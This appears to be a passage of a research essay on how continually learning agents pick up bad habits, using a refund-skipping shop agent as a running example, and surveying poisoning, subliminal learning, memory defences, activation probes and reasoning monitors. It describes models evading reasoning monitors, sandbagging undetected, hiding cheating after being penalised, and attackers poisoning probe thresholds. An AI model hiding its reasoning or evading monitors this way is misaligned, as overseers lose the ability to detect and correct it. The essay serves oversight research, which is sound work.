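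This means that a filter that admits a fixed number of bad lessons doesn't become safer as it admits more good ones. The 45 bad lessons in the example are below the 100 that failed, and at half a lesson a day the filter would take 500 days to admit 250. But this comparison could overstate or understate the risk. All of Souly and colleagues' documents taught the same association, while 45 assorted mistakes may teach 45 different things and have no combined effect. The refund lesson, however, is a single habit that hundreds of conversations could teach repeatedly.

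The researchers tested simple backdoors in models much smaller than today's largest, and did not test an agent that takes actions. When they kept training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, which is encouraging for systems that keep learning. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

### Lessons that no reader can find

A poisoned document contains the behaviour it teaches, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which training data passes on a trait without containing any visible trace of it.

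*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy of the model, the teacher, was told to love cats and then continued lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, trained another copy, the student, on the rest, and asked it to name its favourite animal. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights could all change did so 3% of the time. Training all the weights on 500,000 lists also produced a strong preference for cats.

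A content filter has nothing to work with here. A simplified version of the mathematical explanation shows why. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher differ from them by a small change $\delta$ that carries the trait. On any input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ contains the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by $\eta J_x^\top J_x \delta$. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is

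$$\delta \cdot \eta J_x^\top J_x \delta = \eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

which is never negative, whatever $x$ is about. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, including its fondness for cats. (In Feng and colleagues' experiment an instruction changed the teacher and its weights stayed the same, so the argument there is a guide rather than a proof.)

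The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, and most evidence suggests that this matters a great deal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer between models with different starting weights, but it was usually tiny. Among students whose preference rose above that of every control, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, and 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed.

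Unfortunately, an agent that learns from its own work is an example of the same-model case. Suppose an agent writes a month of transcripts with the refund note in its context, a careful filter removes every conversation about refunds, and the developer fine-tunes the agent on the rest. The remaining transcripts, about delivery times and broken kettles, were still written with the note in context, and the developer is training a copy of the model that wrote them. The cat experiment had the same structure. Nobody seems to have tested whether a work habit can pass on this way, but the effect isn't limited to favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on its teacher's filtered answers to ordinary instructions got 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters, while a control student trained on the unmodified model's answers did not improve.

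Some researchers have doubted that the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when all the weights could change. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak and showed that it came from using one learning rate for every rank. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer without an adapter. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect largely disappears if the model's standing instructions differ between training and testing. This gives the shop little protection, because its agent would normally have the same instructions in both.

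Penalising large weight changes, as a developer might do to preserve safety training, can make the problem worse. When Feng and colleagues did this, high-rank adapters that had barely picked up the preference without the penalty picked it up strongly. They suggest that a simple trait is an easy way to fit the data when the weights can't change much.

Rewriting the data looks more promising, but it has limits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the hidden signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random lists that preserved only each number's frequency, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models. Paraphrasing also can't be used in Cursor's kind of reinforcement learning, which has to train on the model's own actions.

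Filtering the text doesn't help if the trait is passed on through scores. Tang and colleagues had the student write its own training text, screened it for animal words and let the teacher supply only its probabilities for each next token. The preference still passed to the student. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased model can shift a student's behaviour just by choosing which of two answers is better. A developer who uses a copy of the agent to rate the agent's conversations should therefore check the rater as carefully as the conversations.

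### Screening by predicted effect

If reading the data isn't enough, a filter can try to predict what the data will do to the model. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are one way to do this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. Researchers collect the model's activations while it gives answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and while it gives answers that don't. The difference between the two averages is a direction $v$. They then score a training example, with request $x$ and answer $y$, by how much further it lies along that direction than the answer $y_0$ the model would have given by itself:

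$$s(x,y) = \big(a(x,y) - a(x,y_0)\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $a$ stands for the activations. A high score suggests that training on the example would push the model towards the trait. According to the textbook, these scores catch examples that filters based on language models miss.

The developer has to name the trait in advance. For the shop, the developer could compute $v$ by comparing conversations in which the agent insists on the order number with ones in which it doesn't. That seems feasible, but nobody appears to have built such a vector for a working habit. The method also needs access to the model's activations, and it would have to run on every passage to be useful in test-time training.

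Another approach estimates each example's influence on the trained model. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranked training examples by their estimated effect on traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, then removed some of them and retrained the model to check the ranking. Retraining is the only direct test of whether such a score predicts anything. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used the same check and found that filtering by influence could substantially strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. But it also found that a plain harmfulness score, which needs no access to the model's internals, could pick out the examples that mattered. Estimating influence may therefore not be worth the extra work for openly bad advice, but it is more useful for data that looks fine.

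*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested its method on one such dataset, UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations that passes OpenAI's own fine-tuning filter. The method predicts from a dataset whether fine-tuning will make a model misbehave, and it can also identify the rows responsible. When the researchers removed the suspect rows, fine-tuning added less misalignment on three target models than it did with any other filtering method they compared, and tied for the least on a fourth. They measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear how much the filtering would have improved an agent's actions.

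These methods predict how data will affect one model. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model family only partly carried over to others. An agent changes as it learns, so scores computed in March may be less reliable in June.

### Defences for agent memory

Researchers have built more complete filters for notes than for weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that one of them, A-MemGuard, stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces the system's throughput by about 15%. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), A-MemGuard works out what the agent would conclude from each retrieved note separately and flags any note whose conclusion differs too much from the rest. It keeps flagged failures in a second store as warnings for later.

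Agreement is a weak test when the other notes are wrong too. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails once forged notes outnumber genuine ones, because the forgeries then form the consensus. The same could happen at the shop without an attacker. If four of the five retrieved notes praise quick refunds, the note that says to check the order is the outlier. A single note has no others to agree with, and the version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in that case.

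Other defences rely on where a note came from. In Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, the software signs every note and records which earlier notes influenced it and how strongly. Distrust then passes down the line. In simplified form, if $u(m)$ is 1 for an untrusted note and 0 for a trusted one,

$$u(m) = \max\Big(u_{\text{source}}(m),\ \max_{i:\,w_i \ge \tau} u(m_i)\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the influence of the earlier note $m_i$ and $\tau$ is a threshold. If a customer's message leads to a note and the note leads to a monthly summary, the summary still counts as untrusted, and the software won't accept it as grounds for a sensitive action. In a test with three kinds of memory attack, this was the only one of three configurations that reduced the success of all three to zero. The test isolated the mechanism under fixed conditions, so it shows that the rule works when the influence scores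 are right. It doesn't show how often a language model gets those scores right.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built a filter for devices with little memory. It gives each note a score,

$$\rho(m) = \frac{\hat V(m) - \lambda \hat H(m)}{b(m)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the note's estimated value, $\hat H$ its estimated harm, $b$ its size in bytes and $\lambda$ the weight given to harm. The device keeps the notes with the highest scores until it runs out of space. This reduced the memory from 286.7 to 107.4 kilobytes and the success rate of planted notes from 75% to zero. Judging notes by value alone did not keep the planted ones out, because an attacker writes them to look useful. The improvement came from the part of $\hat H$ that charges a note for a doubtful origin. That charge is higher for notes that come from outside, read like instructions or have had no support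 in later sessions.

This scheme would rate the refund lesson highly because the agent worked it out for itself, it doesn't read like an instruction, and later sessions keep supporting it. Its estimated value may also be high, since the software measures helpfulness by how consistently the agent answers, and an agent that refunds everybody gives consistent answers. Defences based on origin are good at keeping strangers' instructions out of memory, but they protect much less against bad conclusions the agent draws from honest work.

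The filter needs the shop's rules to do that. The survey describes a framework called SSGM, in which a governor blocks any memory update that breaks one of the developer's written constraints. The constraint "No note may waive the order lookup" would stop the refund lesson if the checking program classifies praise for quick refunds as a waiver. The developer has to think of each rule beforehand, but a shop usually knows which of its checks protect money.

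Continuing to check notes after admission also helps. *MemGuard* (2026), an unrelated system despite the name, stores a checker's verdict and confidence with each note and later uses them to decide which notes to retrieve, merge or retire. It completed more tasks than the strongest earlier memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. A version that used the checker only on entry completed fewer than the full system. These results measure task success rather than safety, but they fit the refund case, where the evidence against the lesson arrives weeks after the lesson.

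### Harm spread over many harmless items

Someone could get past any of these filters by feeding the agent material one piece at a time, so that no single item looks bad. The survey of threats to agents makes a similar point about notes. Planting a malicious note looks like an ordinary write and exploiting it looks like an ordinary read, so no single session contains evidence of both. Ouyang and Hou's lineage rule has the same weakness. If a summary draws on 200 untrusted notes that each influence it only slightly, none of them may reach the threshold, and the summary would count as trusted.

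One reply is to judge items together. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists clustering as one method, where software groups notes on similar subjects and looks for unusual groups. Counting over long periods can also reveal small changes. Suppose the shop normally gets 20 candidate lessons a day against some check, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Two more a day would go unnoticed. Over 90 days, though, the expected total is 1,800 with a standard deviation of about 42, and the extra 180 lessons would be more than four times that. Counting works only if the normal rate is steady, and a new returns policy could change it overnight.

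Rate limits are the other common reply. An attacker has to submit about 5,000 bad examples to get 250 past a filter that catches 95% of them. If each account may contribute one lesson a day, that would take one account almost 14 years, but a thousand accounts could do it in five days. So the limit should depend on something expensive to duplicate, such as a completed purchase. The shop can also cap the total across all accounts. If the agent may adopt at most 20 lessons about payments a week, a person can read every one.

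Limits on accounts don't prevent honest drift, in which hundreds of real customers each complain once. Judging the lessons together is more useful, because a reviewer who sees forty mild complaints about order numbers side by side can tell how they would change the agent's behavior together.

With weight updates, even reading the whole batch doesn't show what the model will learn from it. The closest substitute is to train a copy of the agent on the batch, give the copy the release test's refund questions, and admit the batch only if the copy still looks up the orders. Cursor already runs a check of this kind when it tests each new version before release. The method suits online fine-tuning and also per-user adapters, though adapters take more resources. Because it tests the trained model instead of inspecting the data, it can also catch subliminal effects and odd generalisations, but only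 those the test questions cover.

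## Can people read what an agent has learned?

If people could read what an agent has learned, they would not have to rely on test questions. Whether they can depends on where the agent stores the lesson. The refund lesson is one sentence in a note store, but in the weights it is a small change to millions or billions of numbers.

### Notes

A shop manager who finds "Quick refunds get good ratings" in the agent's notes can see the problem without training in machine learning. She can edit or delete the sentence and search for similar notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that if an agent has to do most of its reasoning and remembering in words, people have a chance of noticing a worrying change in its goals before it acts on them. This is the main argument for preferring text memory.

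Aether also suggests judging a memory by four criteria: whether it is stored as words or vectors (storage), whether people can follow why the agent fetched a particular item (retrieval), whether people can detach the memory from the model (modularity), and whether the agent reasons in words about what it fetched or can act on it without mentioning it (usage). An ordinary note store does well on storage and modularity but rather badly on retrieval and usage.

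Lessons stored as text can still be hard to review. If the shop's agent proposes 10,000 lessons a day, reading them at ten seconds each takes almost 28 hours. Searching is faster, but a search for "order number" misses "Fast refunds keep people happy". A language model could read everything, but the shop would be relying on that model's judgement, and a general safety classifier would rate the refund lesson harmless. The agent also has no particular reason to write clearly, since it is writing for itself. "RF: no ON if upset" takes up less of the context than a full sentence and may work just as well. A developer can require full sentences and reject any note that a second model can't explain, though the notes will take up more space.

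Retrieval is harder to follow. The software can report that the refund note scored 0.83 against a customer's message and a note about kettles scored 0.79. But each score is a sum of products over hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and nobody can say what most of those coordinates mean. People can still read a log of which notes reached the context.

The most serious weakness of reading an agent's notes is that someone can understand a note and still be wrong about what the agent will do with it. In Shao and colleagues' study, notes about repairing software made a coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests, yet most reviewers would have approved those notes. The effect depends on both the note and the model, so the same note may have a different effect after the developer switches to a new model. Because the notes are separate from the model, testers can run the same requests with and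 without them and compare the results, though this requires an experiment rather than just reading.

Reading an agent's notes can reveal what it has learned if the lessons are in a text store or a long context and somebody has time to read the record. It can't reveal a lesson held in weights, in an adapter or in a store of activations such as Cartridges. If the developer has trained the model on transcripts from work done with the notes, the weights hold a second copy of the lesson, which reading the notes won't reveal.

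### Comparing a model before and after an update

Anyone with the weights from before and after an update can subtract one set from the other, but the result is an enormous list of numbers that is hard to interpret. Comparing the two models' activations on the same text is more informative.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They looked at a layer halfway through each model and computed the average difference at each of the first five tokens,

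$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{new}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{old}}_j(x_i)\big),$$

where $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at token $j$ of passage $x_i$. They then turned $\bar\delta_j$ into words in two ways. One was to insert it into a model's computation and see which tokens the model predicted. The other was to add a multiple of it at every position while the fine-tuned model wrote. A model trained on false facts about baking, asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, produced something closer to a cake recipe.

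To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. GPT-5 could also send a limited number of prompts to the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning. For comparison, another GPT-5 investigator could only chat with the models.

| What the investigator had | Broad aim identified | Specific details identified |
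|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

One of the 33 test models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The investigator identified cats as the subject from the activation differences, without sending any prompts. Comparing activations can therefore reveal something a model learned that nobody could have found by reading its training data.

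The test models were very artificial, though, because each had trained intensively on one theme. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every example shares the theme, so the model can reduce its loss by always favouring it, even on unrelated text. When they added one unrelated document for every ten on the theme, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of themed and unrelated text, no investigator averaged above 2 on their five-point scale, where 2 meant identifying the general topic. Training on broad chat data left little or no trace.

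A shared model retrained on everybody's traffic is closer to the chat-training case, so this method would probably miss its refund habit. An adapter trained on one shop's refund conversations might be narrow enough to leave a trace, but the trace would probably point to refunds and returns, which the shop already knows about. To discover that the agent no longer looks up the order, the shop would need the kind of detail that the investigator found for fewer than a third of the models, even under these favourable conditions.

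Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, took a more direct approach and trained models to describe their own changes. They made thousands of copies $M_i$ of a model, each fine-tuned on something known, and trained one extra adapter $A$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(M_i\oplus A;\; q_i,\, y_i\big),$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the copy with the adapter attached, $q_i$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and $y_i$ is the true answer. If $A$ learns a general skill, it should also get correct answers from copies it has never been attached to.

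In the main test, each copy brought up a secret topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a particular code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter's descriptions averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. When asked without the adapter, the same copies averaged 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored little higher. The adapter still scored above 4.5 when the researchers replaced the codes with an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training.

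Another version of the adapter, trained to report the code itself, got none of the 100 right on any of the five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this task may be inherently harder. The model can report a topic by producing some version of the behaviour, but to report the trigger it has to work backwards from whatever detects it, a bit like recovering a password from its scrambled copy. At the shop, such a tool might report that the agent skips lookups but not that it does so only for customers who complain.

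The skill also transferred poorly to a second task, summarising the news stories that a copy had trained on. An adapter trained for that task averaged 4.22, while the secret-topic adapter scored 1.25 and asking directly scored 1.00. A developer who wanted descriptions of work habits would probably need thousands of example agents with known habits, and the resulting adapter might recognise only similar ones. The researchers hope that larger and more varied training sets will help.

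Both methods depend on the agent's design and suit per-user adapters best. Goel and colleagues trained their method on rank-1 adapters. It still worked well on Gemma3-4B when all the weights had changed, but less well on Qwen3-4B. Test-time training should also allow a comparison with the starting weights, which the software has to keep for the reset, but nobody appears to have tried it.

### Detectors that read activations

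Some safety tools watch a model's activations without trying to read the lesson. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes a score from the activations $h(x)$ at one layer and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold:

$$s(x) = w\cdot h(x) + b, \qquad \text{alarm if } s(x) \ge T.$$

Developers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Probes take little compute to run. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the misuse probes deployed in Google's Gemini. Probes can go out of date because an update changes $h$ while $w$, $b$ and $T$ stay the same. Persona vectors are also directions in activation space, so they could go out of date for the same reason.

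Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes become less accurate after a model is updated. He fitted probes for four purposes on two small models, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 comparisons. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After adapter training, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, or 54% if the base model had first been compressed. In about 14% of cases it ended below 0.70, which he counted as unusable. Compression alone, which stores each weight with fewer bits, caused a drop of at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes became less accurate after fine-tuning on refusals,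 with no comparable drop from compression.

Other results are more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the gap between the two classes, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation seems to have been in directions along which the prompts barely vary, which wouldn't affect the score much.

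Some of this disagreement may come from differences in what the probes detect. Tsatsos used the XSTest prompts, as did Duan for his most durable probe, which had a large drop in only 8% of cases. Duan's probes for personal information had a large drop in 57%. Differences in what the probes detect aren't the whole explanation, because *Relative Representations* also used XSTest. A probe for something as specific as "about to pay without a lookup" might well be one of the more fragile ones, but nobody seems to have built one.

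Stale probes can often be repaired. When Duan fitted new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still present but represented differently. He also repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map $A$ so that $A\,h_{\text{new}}(x) \approx h_{\text{old}}(x)$, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This method repaired all 111 stale cases in his test, but a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring AUC back above 0.70 to count as successful.

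AUC can also stay the same while false alarms rise. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of requests doesn't change, so neither does AUC, but many more harmless requests cross $T$. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. At a shop with 800 refund requests a day, that rise would mean about 121 false alarms a day instead of 8, and staff would probably start ignoring them.

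Duan's kind of repair doesn't reliably fix the threshold. False alarm rates were still well off target in all 27 of Shire and Kim's cases with one standard way of fitting the map, and in 13 with another. A better fix, which also needs no new labels, is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and set $T$ so that 1% of them exceed it. But the stored set has to be trustworthy. With 1,000 prompts, $T$ sits near the tenth-highest score, so someone who slips in ten high-scoring harmful prompts can push it above almost all other scores. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the detector then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A shop that refreshes its stored prompts from recent customer messages would be exposed to this attack.

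Activation detectors therefore need a separate version for each design. A shared model needs a new check and threshold with every release, which software could automate, but if there were a million adapters, each would need its own threshold. Notes and long contexts don't change the weights, but they do change the input, and Shire and Kim cite work in which a fixed threshold became less reliable as inputs shifted. In test-time training, the activations can change every thousand tokens or so, and there are no published measurements of how well probes work under these conditions.

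Training the agent to keep a probe's score low is risky, because the agent can learn to change its activations to evade the probe without changing its behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes left fixed during such training with probes that the researchers update or refit as the model changes. The updating and refitting are meant to keep the score informative.

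### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read this reasoning and flag problems. In a 2025 OpenAI study, GPT-4o monitored a more advanced model during training and found passages such as "Let's hack" that the model had written before cheating on a programming task. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, monitoring worked best when the monitor could read the full reasoning as well as the actions.

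Monitoring written reasoning suits an agent that learns through notes. The refund note is text in the agent's context, and the agent may well write "past notes favour quick refunds, so I'll skip the lookup", which a monitor can catch before the refund is issued. But the agent doesn't have to mention the note, because attention lets the text affect its next action directly. If the lesson is in the weights, there may be nothing to mention. The agent might write "the kettle arrived broken, so I'll refund it", just as an honest but badly trained employee would. To catch that, the monitor has to check the reasoning against the refund policy and find that the lookup is missing.

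Memory that isn't text could weaken monitoring further. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it normally has to put a long chain of reasoning into words. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that if an agent could read and write an opaque memory without producing tokens, it could reason unseen for an unlimited time.

Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable for reasons unrelated to continual learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased" relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on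 sabotage tasks. In one of the measurements, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra complied with instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases at one range of lengths. Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Some successful simulated attacks contained actions but no written reasoning.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in innocent text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks needing little reasoning. Bensinger (2026) also reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra couldn't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. These results are reassuring about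 elaborate plots but less so about refunds, because skipping a lookup takes hardly any reasoning.

The trend may continue. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Some safety experts also worry about Astra's looped architecture, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that they mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

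Reasoning monitors run the same way on all five designs, but they don't count as design-independent because they protect some designs better than others. They protect best when the lesson is a note that the agent discusses before acting, and worst when it is a habit in the weights.

Continual learning could also teach an agent by accident to hide its reasoning from a monitor. In the 2025 study, penalising a model for bad thoughts taught it to hide them while it went on cheating. If a monitor blocks a refund whenever the agent writes that it is skipping the lookup, and the customer then leaves a poor rating, the next training round makes the agent less likely to write that sentence, but not necessarily less likely to skip the lookup. An agent with notes could learn to hide the skipping in one step, by recording that refunds go through more easily when it doesn't mention the lookup. The developer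 can keep the monitor's verdicts out of the notes and the training data, but Aether is unsure how hard that separation will be to maintain, and an agent already learns something about the monitor when a refund fails.

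## How is a changed behaviour traced to a stored text?

A search of the shop agent's notes may turn up a dozen that could explain the unchecked refunds, but reading them doesn't show which one was responsible. Attribution means finding the experience or stored item that caused a behaviour. When lessons are stored as text, the developer can test a note by replaying the case without it and checking whether the agent still skips the lookup. This works only if a log records what was in the model's context when it issued the refund.

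### What the update log has to contain

An update log records what the agent learned, when, from which source and into which part of the system. Tracing a changed behaviour also requires a record of which updates were active when the agent gave each answer, because the update log doesn't show this.

| Design | To record at each update | To record at each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Online fine-tuning | Conversations and rewards used, their order, training settings, the new weights | Version of the weights |
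| Per-user adapter | The same for one customer, plus the version of the base model | Versions of the base and the adapter |
| Test-time training | The text read, where each batch ended, every reset | Starting weights and position in the text |
| Retrieval memory | The entry before and after, its source, the entries it came from, the index version | Entries retrieved, with their order and scores |
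| Long context | The record before and after each summary or cut | The exact input |

Tracing any answer also requires the model version, the sampling settings, the developer's instructions and the results of any tool calls. For the two text designs, saving the model's exact input captures much of this and takes little storage. At about four characters per token, a 10,000-token input takes 40 kilobytes, so 800 refund requests a day take about 32 megabytes.

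*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), a paper on removing information from running agents, describes a suitable record format. Each memory, reply, tool call and summary has an identifier, a type, the turn it came from, and links to the items and original sources it was derived from. The software also marks a checkpoint before inserting memories, making a consequential tool call or shortening the context.

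Software should record the source of each entry from the channel the message arrived on, because language models are bad at identifying it. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), which studies attacks that pass off other people's statements as the user's own, researchers told memory systems to label each entry as belonging to "my owner" or "other". Mem0 labelled 92.4% of entries "my owner", and A-MEM and Hindsight gave every entry that label. With labels like these, the shop could trace the refund note but blame the wrong person for it.

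### Removing one entry at a time

Let $B$ be the behaviour, here a refund without a lookup, and $M$ the set of entries in the context. The effect of entry $m_i$ is

$$E_i = P(B \mid M) - P(B \mid M \setminus \{m_i\}).$$

Suppose the agent has 400 notes and the log shows that it retrieved 12 of them before the bad refund. The other 388 were not in the context, so they can't have affected that answer directly. Removing each of the 12 in turn and replaying the task 50 times takes 600 runs, plus 50 with all the notes in place for comparison. If the true rate of unchecked refunds is 80% with all 12 notes, stays at 80% after 11 of the removals, and drops to 5% without the note about quick refunds and good ratings, that note raises the rate by 75 percentage points.

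The replays only estimate these rates. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.95}{50}} \approx 0.064,$$

so the 95% margin is about 13 points either way, which leaves no doubt about the refund note. For a harmless note, where both rates are 80%, the margin is about 16 points, and with 11 such notes one could easily look guilty by chance. The developer should rerun any borderline result. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 490 replays of each version, or 6,400 runs altogether.

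If only one note caused the change, halving takes far fewer runs than removing notes one at a time. Software removes six of the twelve notes at once. If the rate falls, the responsible note is among those six, and otherwise it is among the other six. Repeating this on the remaining candidates takes at most four rounds, or 200 runs at 50 replays each. With rates as far apart as 80% and 5%, ten replays per round, or 40 runs in total, would identify the right note more than 97% of the time. The difference between the two methods grows with the number of candidates. If all 400 notes had been in the context, removing them one at a time would take 20,000 runs and halving would take 450.

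A useful first test is to replay the case with all 12 notes removed. If the agent still skips most lookups, the notes aren't the main cause, and the developer should look elsewhere, perhaps in the weights.

Removing a note from the context is also different from deleting it from the store. After a deletion, retrieval adds the thirteenth-ranked note in its place, and that note may contain the same lesson. Software should therefore hold the other 11 notes fixed when testing whether a note caused the refund, and run retrieval again when testing whether deleting the note would prevent the next one.

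*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a variation that changes only the text's stated source. If the agent skips the lookup when the note is labelled as a manager's instruction but not when it is labelled as a customer's remark, the fault may be in the label.

### Replaying the case faithfully

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chatbot because an agent's actions can have real effects. Replaying the 650 runs above with a live payment system would issue nearly 500 more refunds. *Forgetting Without Restarting* handles this by running consequential tools in a shadow mode without real effects, while read-only tools run on a saved copy of the environment or return their recorded results.

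The replay also has to match the original run. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, repeats every recorded action and checks that each observation is byte-for-byte identical to the original. If they all match, it replaces an action and lets the agent continue. As a control, it replays the agent's original action through the same procedure, because restarting an agent partway through a job could itself change the outcome. *ReplayRCA* relies on a deterministic environment, and a shop with real customers is not deterministic. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* criticises earlier replay tools, including Causal Agent Replay and REFLECT, for not reporting how closely their replays match the original runs.

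A replay without the note should restart from the moment the note entered the context, because what the agent wrote afterwards may reflect the note. Suppose the agent read the refund note, wrote "I'll skip the lookup" and then paid. If the replay removes the note but keeps that sentence, the agent will probably pay again, and it will look as though the note didn't cause the payment.

This may explain some results in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,351 records of agents at work and labelled the main cause of one action in each. They then removed each earlier item in turn, left the rest of the record unchanged, and measured how much less likely the action became. Removing the labelled cause reduced the likelihood most in 54% of cases. For unsafe actions, the figure was 85% when the cause came immediately before the action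 but only 37% when other steps came between them. Language models helped produce the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that some records have other plausible explanations.

### When notes duplicate or depend on each other

Removing one note at a time won't identify the cause if either of two notes is enough to produce the behaviour. This may well be the normal case, since hundreds of customers could have taught the shop's agent the same lesson. A different problem arises when notes produce the behaviour only in combination, such as "treat upset customers as priority cases" and "priority cases don't need an order lookup". Invented figures for notes A and B show what each test would find.

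| | Either note is enough | Both notes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked refunds with neither note | 5% | 5% |
| With only A, or only B | 80% | 5% |
| With both | 80% | 80% |
| Effect of removing one note | 0 points | 75 points |
| Effect of adding one note alone | 75 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value of each note | 37.5 points | 37.5 points |

Halving has trouble with both patterns. If either note alone is enough to cause the behaviour and the two fall into different halves, removing one half changes nothing, so the search wrongly rules out that half. Removing each half in turn reveals the problem, because neither removal lowers the rate. If both notes are needed, the search stops after finding one and misses the other.

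The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of sharing out the gains of a joint effort, averages a note's effect over every set of other notes it could join. With $n$ notes and $v(R)$ for the rate of unchecked refunds when only the notes in $R$ are present, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{m_i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{m_i\}) - v(R)\big].$$

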